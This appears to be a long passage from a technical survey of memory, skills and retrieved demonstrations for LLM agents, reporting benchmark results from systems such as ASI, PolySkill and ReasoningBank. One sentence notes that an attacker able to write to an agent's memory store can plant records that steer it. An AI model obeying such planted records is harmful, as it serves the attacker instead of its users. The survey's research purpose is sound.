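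Later designs put some checking back. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), each function has conditions that should hold before and after it runs, and a language model can check them against the current page. A function's parameters can also be descriptions of page elements, which a vision-language model matches to the real elements when the function runs. *WebXSkill* (2026) stores web skills that the agent can both execute and read.

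*SkillCraft* (2026) compared functions that agents saved with parameters and then called with single-use scripts that agents wrote with all the values fixed in the code. The functions ran successfully 97% to 99% of the time, and the scripts 68%. The paper attributes the drop to the agent losing its chance to recover and adapt when it uses a script. The scripts were cheaper when they worked, so they suit tasks in which little can go wrong.

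### Most of the gain may come from testing

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of routines an agent calls with routines it reads. Its system, ASI (agent skill induction), learns online from its own attempts, as AWM does, but writes Python functions and tests them before keeping them.

Suppose the agent has answered a question about customer reviews in a shop's admin pages. If a language model judges the attempt successful, ASI writes functions from the trajectory. The clicks on "Marketing" and "All Reviews" become `open_marketing_reviews`, and the steps of typing a search term and clicking "Search" become `search_reviews`. ASI then rewrites the trajectory to use these functions and runs the new version on the website.

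Before the rerun, ASI deletes any ordinary steps after the last function call. In this example, the original trajectory ended with the agent sending the answer "2" to the user. If that step stayed in, the rerun would give the right answer even if the functions did nothing. With the step deleted, the agent has to finish the task from wherever the functions leave it. ASI keeps the functions only if the judge accepts the new attempt, the attempt used at least one of them, and every call changed the page. The stock-level function would have failed ASI's rule, which is stricter than SkillWeaver's.

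On WebArena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASI completed 40.4% of tasks, AWM 36.3% and an agent without skills 32.7%. ASI's lead over AWM is about 33 tasks out of 812. ASI also took 5.0 steps per task on average, compared with 5.9 for AWM and 5.6 for the agent without skills.

Unlike AWM, ASI tests its routines and lets the agent call them. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues examined these two differences separately on the shopping site's 187 tasks.

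| What the agent gets | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Untested routines, as text in the prompt | 32.6 |
| Tested routines, as code in the prompt | 36.4 |
| Tested routines, as text in the prompt | 39.0 |
| Tested routines, as callable functions | 40.1 |

Replacing untested text with tested text added 6.4 points. Making the tested routines callable added another 1.1 points, or two tasks. Code that the agent could read but not run did worse than text, partly because the agent kept trying to call it.

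The first row may be wrong. It gives 32.6% for untested text, but in the main results for the same site, 32.6% is the score of the agent without skills, and AWM scored 34.8%. If 34.8% is the right number, testing added 4.2 points, which is still several times what callability added.

Testing changed what the agent stored. AWM added new workflows after 31.4% of attempts, while ASI produced functions that passed the test after 15.6%. AWM's workflows for the shop also had unclear boundaries. One combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, which is awkward guidance when the task is to add the product to the cart. Another was labeled as being for gaming accessories, although its steps would find any product.

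*Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) found that retrieved skills worked better when stored as text than as code, averaged over several models. For an agent that worked on whole tasks, text skills did 1.2 points worse than no memory and code skills 4.1 points worse. For an agent that worked on subtasks, text skills did 1.9 points better than no memory and code skills 0.5 points better. The gaps between the formats, 2.9 and 1.4 points, are small, like ASI's 1.1-point gap in favor of code, so the format probably matters less than which routines the agent gets.

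### Callable routines help more on long tasks

Calling a subroutine saves few steps in a short task, so Wang, Gandhi and colleagues wrote a small set of longer tasks, such as adding several products to a cart or updating both addresses of a customer who has moved. Averaged over the five sites, the agent reached 80% of intermediate checkpoints with ASI, 59% with AWM and 41% without skills.

In the address task, the agent without skills visited irrelevant pages and ran out of its 50 steps. With AWM's text it finished in 27 steps. With ASI it needed four, because one function opened the address settings and another filled in the form.

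The average difference between ASI and AWM is 21 points here, compared with four on the ordinary WebArena tasks. It again reflects the combined effect of testing and callability. But each extra step in a long task is another chance for an error, so callability plausibly accounts for more of the gain than it did on the shopping site. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues attribute the higher success to easier planning, since an agent with larger actions has fewer details to manage.

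### Functions are tied to their website

Code has to refer to particular buttons and menus, which differ between sites. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested ASI's functions from WebArena's copies of websites on real sites, with ten tasks each on Target, Reddit and Google Maps. The function for searching products still worked on Target, but the one for sorting them didn't, because WebArena's shop sorts with a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar. The agents usually noticed when functions no longer fit and seldom called them. ASI did better than AWM on Target (90% against 80%) and Reddit (76.7% against 56.7%), and slightly worse on Google Maps (93.3% against 100%). With ten tasks per site, these gaps are rough estimates.

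Larger tests have found very little reuse. *PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that on websites the agents hadn't seen, the reuse rate for stored functions was below 9% for ASI and below 3% for SkillWeaver. With one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SkillWeaver's results also got worse over time because the tasks it set itself grew more complicated and specific.

PolySkill borrows polymorphism from software engineering. The first time an agent works on a shopping site, it writes an abstract class, which lists the functions any shopping site should have, such as searching for a product, adding it to the cart and checking out. It then writes the code for each function on that site. When the agent later visits Walmart, it recognises a shopping site and already knows which functions it has to work out there. The agent can write a longer routine that combines these functions just once, because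 the routine refers to the abstract versions and each site has its own code for them.

Yu and colleagues tested this on Mind2Web with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also judged each task as a whole, a method that agrees with people about 85% of the time. The table shows success rates in percent, first with a fixed library and then with one that the agent kept updating during the test.

| | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
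|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 53.8 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| ASI, fixed | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| PolySkill, fixed | 55.4 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| ASI, updated | 59.4 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| PolySkill, updated | 63.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |

With a fixed library, agents using ASI did worse than agents with no skills in all three tests, and those using PolySkill did in unfamiliar domains. Updating the library improved results for both systems by more than switching from ASI to PolySkill did. Much of the value of callable routines seems to come from writing them on the site where the agent will use them.

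An exploration experiment supports the same conclusion. After practising only on Target, an agent with PolySkill raised its success rate there from 60.5% to 77.0%, with a skill-use rate of 52.1%. On Amazon, its success rate was 48.5%, barely above the 47.3% of an agent without skills, and its skill-use rate was 3.5%. How far PolySkill improves reuse overall is unclear because the paper gives inconsistent figures. The introduction reports 31% reuse on unseen websites, compared with less than 18% for earlier methods, while the conclusion reports 73%, compared with less than 31%.

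### Skill files written by people

Many coding agents now load "skills" of another kind, folders containing written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. The agent reads the instructions when a task seems to call for them and may run the scripts, so a skill can combine routines to read with routines to call. People usually write these skills from their own expertise, without using trajectories.

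*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such files help on 87 tasks in eight fields, from cybersecurity to finance, with a program checking each result. Each of 18 combinations of model and agent software attempted every task with and without the task's skill files. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where models probably know most of the procedures already.

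The average is probably higher than a typical user would see, because Li, Liu and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) cautions that nearly all evidence for skill files comes from tests in which someone has picked the right file for the task, and proposes also testing agents that must choose from a whole installed library. Scores from different versions of SkillsBench are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of its 87 tasks were in the 86-task version that an earlier study had used, and some of those 79 had changed.

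In SkillsBench, skill files that agents wrote for themselves lowered their success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points on three combinations, compared with having no files, while human-made files raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, or spent effort on writing them that it needed for the task. Sometimes the files contained errors stated as fact. Agents in SkillWeaver and ASI did benefit from routines they wrote themselves. The difference may be that they wrote the routines after a successful attempt and tested them, whereas the SkillsBench agents wrote their files before trying the task.

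Even good files lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because they prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would do, replaced a better approach that the model would have chosen, or sent the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. Files of standard length raised success by 21.5 points, while the most exhaustive ones raised it by 0.7. In the ten tasks that gained most, Li, Liu and colleagues found that the useful content included scripts with well-chosen default settings, exact file format requirements, and known quirks of the data.

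### Compiling trajectories into programs

In SkillWeaver and ASI, a language model still decides when to call each function. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, removed the agent altogether for tasks that recur. Their compiler is itself an agent. It reads successful trajectories of one kind of task and writes a program in the form of a graph, in which each node does one step. The nodes come in three types:

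- An execute node runs ordinary code, such as fetching a list of alarms.
- A decide node asks a small model to choose from a fixed set of options.
- A generate node has a language model write free text.

A decide node can get its options from the app while the program is running. One task was to follow every Spotify artist in a given genre who has at least a certain number of followers. The program fetches the list of genres, asks the small model which one the user means, and does everything else in code. A similar node could in principle handle the airport list by reading it and asking the model which airport fits the request, though García-Carrasco and colleagues worked with apps' programming interfaces, not web pages.

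They tested three kinds of task from AppWorld: following artists, changing alarms and deleting songs released before or after a given year. The compiler received 46 successful trajectories in total, and the test used 30 new instances, ten of each kind. They also tried the opposite approach, putting all the trajectories for a kind of task in the prompt and having the model write a single Python program for the new instance.

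| | Solved, out of 30 | Average cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 29 | $0.002644 | 46 s |
| All trajectories in the prompt | 30 | $0.008056 | 16.4 s |
| Compiled workflow | 30 | $0.000019 | 0.6 s |

The trajectories in the prompt were enough to solve every instance, so compiling them lowered the cost but didn't raise the success rate. With the trajectories in the prompt, the model has to reread about 115,000 tokens of demonstrations for each new instance, which made this approach three times as expensive as the ordinary agent, even with the provider's discount for repeated text. Retrieving only a few trajectories would narrow the gap, but García-Carrasco and colleagues didn't test that. The median cost, which an occasional expensive run affects less, was $0.000023 for the compiled workflow and $0.002276 for the agent, a ratio of 98.

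Compiling costs money up front. If C is the cost of producing the trajectories and compiling them, a is the cost of an agent run and r is the cost of a workflow run, the workflow pays for itself after N runs:

N = C / (a − r)

For the artist task, C was $0.110, a was $0.002247 and r was $0.000023, so N is about 50. N was 41 for the alarm task and 31 for the song task. If someone does a task only a few times, it is cheaper to leave it to the agent.

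The number of trajectories matters because a single one can't show which details vary. When the compiler had one trajectory, the artist workflow still solved all ten test instances, but the alarm workflow solved four and the song workflow two. The compiler had seen one type of alarm moved in one direction, and it wrote both details into the program as part of the procedure. With three trajectories, all three workflows solved every instance.

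The test doesn't show how a compiled workflow handles a differently worded request, because every instruction in it had also appeared in the trajectories and only the users and their data were new. The researchers also matched each instance to its workflow in advance. In ordinary use, another part of the system would have to recognise when a new request fits a stored workflow and send all other requests to an agent. García-Carrasco and colleagues leave that for later work, and suggest starting with a search for past tasks that resemble the request.

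## When do retrieved demonstrations mislead an agent?

Retrieved records can both help and mislead an agent because it follows them. The agent may repeat an error in a record, or apply a sound record to a task it doesn't fit. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these failures, but several of these remedies need a reliable way to judge whether an attempt succeeded, which an agent working on real tasks may not have.

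### Agents repeat the errors they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents follow their records. Their three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about patients' health records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies types of attack from network data. For each new task, the software retrieved one to four similar past tasks and their outputs. Each agent's store began with 100 records, or 180 for the driving agent. The agents then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for adding to the store. The table shows the percentage of tasks they got right.

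| What the software adds to the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The health-records agent did worse with 2,411 records of mixed quality than with its original 100. Its accuracy more than doubled when the software kept only correct attempts.

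Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following," meaning that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the retrieved output. That correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. They found stronger evidence in a test on the driving agent, where they kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the agent's own stored outputs with the true paths. The agent did better with the true paths from the start. When the software had stored every attempt, or every attempt that the language model approved, the gap widened during the run. The agent imitated wrong outputs from the store on similar tasks, and the software stored those imitations too, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. When the software stored only correct attempts, the gap closed by the end of the run.

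Besides filtering what enters the store, a system can delete records that have proved unhelpful. Xiong and colleagues' software deletes a record if, after enough retrievals, the agent's average result on the tasks for which it was retrieved is poor. When results were judged against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged them instead, deletion barely changed accuracy on health records and lowered it on the other two. Accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, below the 60.3% the agent reached with its original 100 records, probably because the judge deleted good records along with bad ones.

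Both remedies therefore depend on the judge, and a working agent rarely has known correct answers to check against. ASI gets around this for functions by rerunning them before storing them. ReasoningBank was much less sensitive to its judge's accuracy, perhaps because an agent can ignore poor advice more easily than a worked example of the wrong answer.

Because agents follow what they retrieve, an attacker who can write to a store can also plant records that steer the agent.

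### Deleting a bad lesson doesn't delete its effects

Suppose a stored lesson tells a household agent to put the potato on the counter before heating it. The agent follows the lesson, and the software saves the trajectory. Even if someone later deletes the lesson, a language model that reads the trajectory may write the same lesson again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but never lessons. For each task, the software retrieves up to five trajectories and either gives them to the agent unchanged or has a language model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. The software picks the option that has worked best on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call that guidance requires,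 and discards any guidance when the task ends.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared this with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7 | 96.0 |
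| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the guidance helped in every case, and far more for the weaker model, Llama-4-Scout. But the table can't show that error reproduction was the cause, because guidance written for the present task may simply be better than guidance written for an earlier one.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested directly whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons. They marked a lesson as suspect when the agent scored at least five points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it hadn't. In most of the six settings, lessons from runs influenced by a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect themselves. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks. Those lessons and the ones derived from them would then look harmful even if they contained no errors.

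They also measured how wrong lessons affect an agent that uses them. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons for AppWorld, each pair giving a correct and an incorrect rule for the same situation. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no lessons, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. That is about five more tasks solved with correct lessons than with none, and about one fewer with incorrect lessons.

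The success rate of a lessons-only memory on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before it was stored. But when Wang, Panaganti and Zhou permanently added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A strong model can evidently approve a lesson that is worse than guidance written afresh from the trajectories.

### Stores that lack the right kind of task

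Top-K search returns the nearest records even when none is close to the query. Ferraz and colleagues tested this by restricting the store to either the easy or the hard group of ALFWorld tasks. The table shows success rates in percent for Ministral 3-8B, with four demonstrations chosen once by task description.

| Trajectories in the store | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 8.2 | 0.0 |
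| Easy tasks only | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Hard tasks only | 40.2 | 62.8 |
| Both | 63.5 | 65.0 |

When the store held only easy trajectories, the agent completed about four of the 61 hard games, compared with about 40 when it held both easy and hard ones. Searching again at every step raised the completion rate only from 7.1% to 9.3%. The agent still did better with the unsuitable demonstrations than with none, but it lost almost all the benefit of retrieval.

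The mismatch does less harm when the demonstrations come from harder tasks. Trajectories of hard tasks raised success on easy tasks from 8.2% to 40.2%, probably because a hard task includes most of the steps of an easy one. For example, a trajectory of heating an egg and putting it on a table also shows how to find, carry and put down an object, whereas a trajectory of cleaning a mug doesn't show how to use a microwave.

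On ScienceWorld, trajectories from easy tasks transferred somewhat better. With two demonstrations from a store of easy tasks, Ministral completed 12.2% of the hard tasks, compared with 5.1% with no demonstrations and 21.9% with the full store.

Collecting trajectories of the missing types restored the whole gain in the ALFWorld test. An agent can also collect some of these trajectories itself. Xiong and colleagues sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group at a time, so that each change of group left the store out of date. When only correct attempts were stored, the agents' final performance was close to what it had been with the tasks in mixed order. This works only if the agent can complete some of the new tasks without help, and Ministral completed none of the hard ALFWorld games unaided.

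A system can also reject poor matches by setting a minimum similarity, as JARVIS-1 does. This keeps out irrelevant records but doesn't supply the missing ones.

### More examples help only up to a point

With the full store and static retrieval, Ministral completed 39.3% of ALFWorld games with one demonstration, 51.0% with two and 64.2% with four. On ScienceWorld, its results rose from 26.6% with one demonstration to 34.7% with two, then fell slightly to 33.6% with four. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to demonstrations that conflict or transfer poorly, and to the limited amount of text that a small model can use. Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, the long-input model, gained more from additional demonstrations.

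Their clearest example of harm is on hard ScienceWorld tasks when the store contains only hard tasks. The success rate fell from 18.0% with one demonstration to 15.4% with two and 13.0% with four, a loss of about three tasks out of 64.

The last of these numbers may be a misprint. With four demonstrations, the published success rate on easy tasks is 20.4% for a store of easy trajectories, down from 43.5% with two demonstrations, and 41.6% for a store of hard trajectories, up from 24.1%. Both changes are implausible, and both disappear if the table's two rows for four demonstrations were swapped. The success rates on hard tasks would then be 18.0%, 15.4% and 17.7%, which shows no clear decline. When the agent searched at every step instead, its success rate on hard tasks rose with K, from 19.5% to 22.9% and then 24.0%.

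Wang, Panaganti and Zhou provide better evidence that an agent can have too many examples. Using Qwen3-Coder-Next, they varied the number of trajectories that Anti-Persistence retrieves.

| Trajectories retrieved | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 54.0 |
| 10 | 91.3 | 48.7 |

With ten retrieved trajectories instead of five, the agent completed about six fewer games on ALFWorld and five fewer requests on WebShop. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest that the extra trajectories are less closely related to the task and dilute the useful ones. Two things make the result less certain. A language model often turns the trajectories into guidance, so the agent doesn't always see ten full examples. The default value also performed best for all four settings they varied, on both benchmarks, which may mean they chose the defaults using the same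 tests.

No single K suits every case. Ferraz and colleagues advise using the largest K before success stops rising, which has to be found by testing. They chose K = 2 for their own later experiments, mainly because longer prompts cost more.

### Details that no longer apply

A relevant, successful trajectory can still mislead an agent if it contains values that belong to the old task. An earlier run might show how to email an expense report, and the agent might follow it correctly but send the new report to the old recipient. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, the remedy is to have a language model write a short note about the old trajectory after the new task arrives. Li, Wang and colleagues call this query-conditioned reuse. The note has four parts, illustrated here with an invented expense report:

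- **The workflow that still applies:** find the report, check its total, attach it and send it.
- **Values to look up again:** the recipient, the month and the location of the file. The note names these but leaves out the old values.
- **Conditions for using the workflow:** the report must already have a manager's approval. If it doesn't, the agent should not follow the old procedure.
- **A final check:** confirm that the sent message has the right attachment.

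AWM also leaves the old values out of its workflows, but it writes those workflows in advance, whereas this note depends on the current task and its starting screen.

Li, Wang and colleagues kept the search the same and varied only what the agent received from it. They collected 623 successful trajectories from WebArena, AppWorld and WorkArena, a set of office tasks that agents do in a browser. They rewrote the original tasks into 2,391 new ones, usually by changing people, files, dates or other details. For each new task, an embedding search found five trajectories and a language model chose one. The agent attempted the task with no memory, with the full trajectory, with a summary written before the new task was known, or with the note. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for everything except the embedding search.

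| What the agent receives | WebArena success (%) | WorkArena success (%) | AppWorld success (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.5 | 36.6 | 47.1 | 15,200 |
| Summary written in advance | 40.2 | 45.9 | 57.6 | 8,100 |
| Full trajectory | 43.8 | 49.6 | 61.4 | 18,400 |
| Note for this task | 54.7 | 60.4 | 71.8 | 9,400 |

The note beat the full trajectory by 10 to 11 points on each benchmark and used about half as many tokens, including those spent writing it. The agents with memory were all warned that past records were only advisory, so a general warning doesn't seem to be enough to stop an agent from copying old details.

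The advantage depends on how much has changed since the stored task. The next table shows how many points each kind of memory added to an agent's success rate, compared with no memory.

| Changes from the stored task | Full trajectory | Summary written in advance | Note for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +26.9 | +18.2 | +29.6 |
| One value | +19.3 | +15.6 | +28.6 |
| Two or three values, or one central constraint | +9.7 | +10.2 | +24.5 |
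| At least four values, or both the main subject and the starting state | +2.2 | +5.3 | +20.1 |

The note was only 2.7 points better than the full trajectory when nothing had changed, but the full trajectory was almost useless when a great deal had changed. In these tasks, the agent used an outdated value 46.9% of the time with the full trajectory and 10.9% with the note. It found the correct new values in 31.7% of them with the full trajectory and 77.8% with the note. These counts come from people who examined the agents' actions and agreed well with one another.

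Every kind of memory helped less when the stored trajectories were long. For trajectories of 5 to 10 actions, the full trajectory added 18.4 points and the note added 21.9. For those of more than 35 actions, the gains fell to 2.9 and 13.2 points. Length may not be the only cause, because the tasks with the longest trajectories were also much harder. Without memory, the agent completed 18.9% of them, compared with 55.2% of the tasks with the shortest trajectories.

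These results probably overstate how much memory helps in general. Every new task was a rewrite of a task in the store, and the five search results included a usable trajectory 97.8% of the time. An ordinary store would often have nothing so close, as in Ferraz and colleagues' test with the wrong group of tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues also used only successful trajectories and gave the agent one at a time. They didn't test the four parts of the note separately, so a simpler note might work as well. The success rate with notes fell from 62.3% to 56.1% when the agent used the first search result instead of the one the language model chose.

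### Lessons that their own source contradicts

An agent could in principle consult the trajectory behind a note, but most systems that store lessons give it only the lesson, so it can't find out that a lesson is wrong before acting on it. For the ALFWorld lamp tasks, ExpeL produced an incorrect rule that the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. In one of the runs behind the rule, the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil next to it, and the game ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. In a later game, an agent that followed the rule switched on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task finished and failed. It had solved the same game without memory.

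Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this memory-induced degradation in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. An average success rate can hide it, so they measure two rates. For each task, they first take the majority result of three runs without memory.

Gain = P(success with memory | the agent usually fails without it)

Regression = P(failure with memory | the agent usually succeeds without it)

Suppose an agent without memory usually solves 80 of 100 tasks. With memory, it fails 4 of those 80 and solves 10 of the other 20. Its regression is 5%, its gain is 50%, and its overall success rate rises from 80% to 86%.

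Some regression happens by chance, because an agent doesn't act the same way every time. To measure this, Lee and colleagues ran the agent without memory three more times and found a regression of 9.7%, averaged over eight sets of tasks. ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank had similar or higher rates. On average, then, the measure detects little harm from these systems beyond chance. The harm is clearer in individual cases.

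Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three original runs without memory, and had a language model compare each failure with a successful run.

| Cause of the failure | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was sound but didn't cover this task | 41 |
| The agent misread or misapplied a sound lesson | 45 |
| The agent followed one lesson when a better one was available | 28 |
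| No link to memory | 171 |

Slightly more than half of the failures involved a lesson the agent had followed. In one AppWorld case, a user asked the agent to do what a friend had requested in a text message. A ReasoningBank note recommended replying by text to a contact who asks for information. The friend hadn't asked for a reply, but the agent sent one, and the task failed because of the extra message. The type of error varied by system. Of ExpeL's 101 failures, 31 came from wrong rules, while only two of AWM's 68 came from wrong workflows. AWM's workflows tended to fail because the agent misused them or applied them to the wrong task.

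WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, links each lesson to its source. For every past run, a language model explains why the run succeeded or failed and writes up to three lessons. All the lessons go into the prompt, while the explanations and full trajectories stay in files that the agent can open. The prompt includes instructions to check a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to check again whenever an action fails.

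With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the same lessons but no links, and 90.2 with the links. Regression fell from 9.7% without memory to 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links, so good lessons seem to make an agent more consistent as well as more capable. The links also halved the number of failures that the language model traced to wrong or unsuitable lessons, from 26 to 13.

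Access to the sources probably explains only part of the benefit, because the version without links also lacked the instruction to check lessons. In the three text games, the agent with links did better by 0.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the game and difficulty, even in runs where it never opened a source. It also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent more selective. The sources themselves seem to matter most when the agent opens one because an action has failed or because it doubts a lesson. In those cases it led the agent without links by 10.4 points, compared with 3.4 points when it opened one as a routine check.

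Lessons from failed runs are useful but riskier, because a language model has to guess which action caused the failure. With lessons from failures alone, links lowered regression from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, and from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld. Lee and colleagues' agent had few lessons to check, since each memory came from at most 54 runs. The agent cost 1.17 times as much per task as the one with lessons alone. A much larger memory wouldn't fit in the prompt, so the agent would have to search for the relevant lessons.

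### Searching only when the agent needs help

An agent that searches only when it is stuck avoids some irrelevant records and the context churn that searching at every step can cause. In *Ask Only When Needed*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide when to search. In their system, ProactAgent, the agent can search the store as one of its actions, and it writes its own query. The store holds facts, notes on past episodes, and lessons from successes, failures and comparisons between runs.

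The training has to teach the model which searches were worth making, and the result of a whole task doesn't reveal that. Cai and colleagues therefore return the game to the moment of a search and let the agent continue without it. They compare the two continuations:

Δ = (R₁ − R₀) + λ · (T₀ − T₁) / T₀

R₁ and T₁ are the game's reward and the number of steps with the search, R₀ and T₀ are the same without it, and λ sets how much speed counts. The model receives a bonus of 0.5 for that run if Δ is positive and a penalty of 0.5 if it is negative. If the agent succeeds both ways but takes 12 steps with the search and 20 without it, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4λ, so the search earns a bonus. A search that turns a success into a failure normally earns a penalty. Each comparison uses only one run with the search and one without, so chance can determine the result, and the signal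 becomes useful only over many comparisons.

With Qwen2.5-7B, Cai and colleagues' ProactAgent reached a 73.5% success rate on ScienceWorld. The same model with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and Reflexion's written notes reached 55.5%. ProactAgent also needed fewer steps, 18.4 against 27.5. On ALFWorld its advantage was small, at 71.3% against 67.2%, and reinforcement learning without memory reached 67.7%.

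The timing of searches alone can't account for most of the ScienceWorld lead, since the two systems also have different stores and training. Removing the comparison reward from a version of ProactAgent lowered its success rate from 70.5% to 65.0%, and that drop is the best estimate of what the reward adds. Cai and colleagues didn't test a version of their trained agent that searched at every step, and ProactAgent still receives some stored items at the start of each task.

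The training also requires an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state. A text game can do this, but a live website usually can't once the agent has placed an order or sent a message.

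## Which models gain, and can a model be trained to use retrieved trajectories?

Models differ widely in how much they gain from the same demonstrations. Very small models often can't follow them, and in one 2026 test the strongest models did worse with memory than without it. Training a model with demonstrations in its prompt helps it use them far better, even on types of task left out of the training.

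### Seven frozen models with the same demonstrations

Ferraz and colleagues gave seven small open models the same stores of expert trajectories. The table shows each model's success rate (%) on each game, without demonstrations and with the retrieval setting that worked best for that model and game. The number before the "B" in a model's name is how many billions of weights it has.

| Model | ALFWorld, none | ALFWorld, best | ScienceWorld, none | ScienceWorld, best |
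|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 5.2 | 25.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.7 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 29.9 | 83.6 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 5.2 | 81.3 | 3.4 | 27.5 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 4.5 | 64.2 | 10.4 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 47.8 | 7.4 | 27.5 |

On ALFWorld, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters gained 12 to 20 points from retrieval, and larger ones gained 40 to 76. Gains were less closely related to size on ScienceWorld, where Llama 3.2 3B gained more than Qwen 2.5-7B. A model's score without retrieval did not reliably predict its gain. On ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B-1M both started at 5.2%, but the first reached 25.4% with retrieval and the second reached 81.3%.

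Each model's best result slightly overstates its performance, because it is the highest of up to 18 settings tried on the same test tasks. The 83.6% also comes from the model that may have seen ALFWorld in training. The 1M version is better evidence because it started from such a low score, although it may have inherited some familiarity with the game from the standard model. On hard tasks alone, the weakest models' gains are difficult to distinguish from chance. With two demonstrations, Gemma completed three more of the 61 hard ALFWorld games and one more of the 64 hard ScienceWorld tasks.

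### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

When a stronger model gains less from retrieved trajectories, part of the reason is that it has fewer failures left to fix. On ALFWorld, RAP raised the success rate by 33.6 points for GPT-3.5, 16.4 for Llama 2 13B and only 9.0 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 failed only 19 of the 134 games without RAP and 7 with it, a 63% reduction. Failures fell by 70% for GPT-3.5 and 26% for Llama 2. By this measure, GPT-4 used the memory nearly as well as GPT-3.5 did, and Llama 2 used it poorly.

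*REM* (2026) found that documents drawn from past experience helped weaker coding agents and hurt stronger ones. It tested five models on software repair with and without such a document. Without it, they resolved between 20% and 53% of the tasks. The three weaker models gained 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points from the document. The two strongest did worse under every memory condition, by 2.0 to 9.1 points, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the retrieved document with an ideal one, so bad search results can't explain it. Their explanation is that a strong agent would have found the defect alone, and the document displaces its reasoning.

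Each model had a single run in this comparison. If the test had 99 tasks, as the published percentages indicate, Opus 4.8 lost eight, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The weaker models' gains are no more certain. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, gained an average of 2.0 points over three runs. The memory was also mostly a written document. Adding a record of another run's edits, which is closer to a trajectory, cut the gain of the small model Haiku 4.5 from 4.0 points to 1.0.

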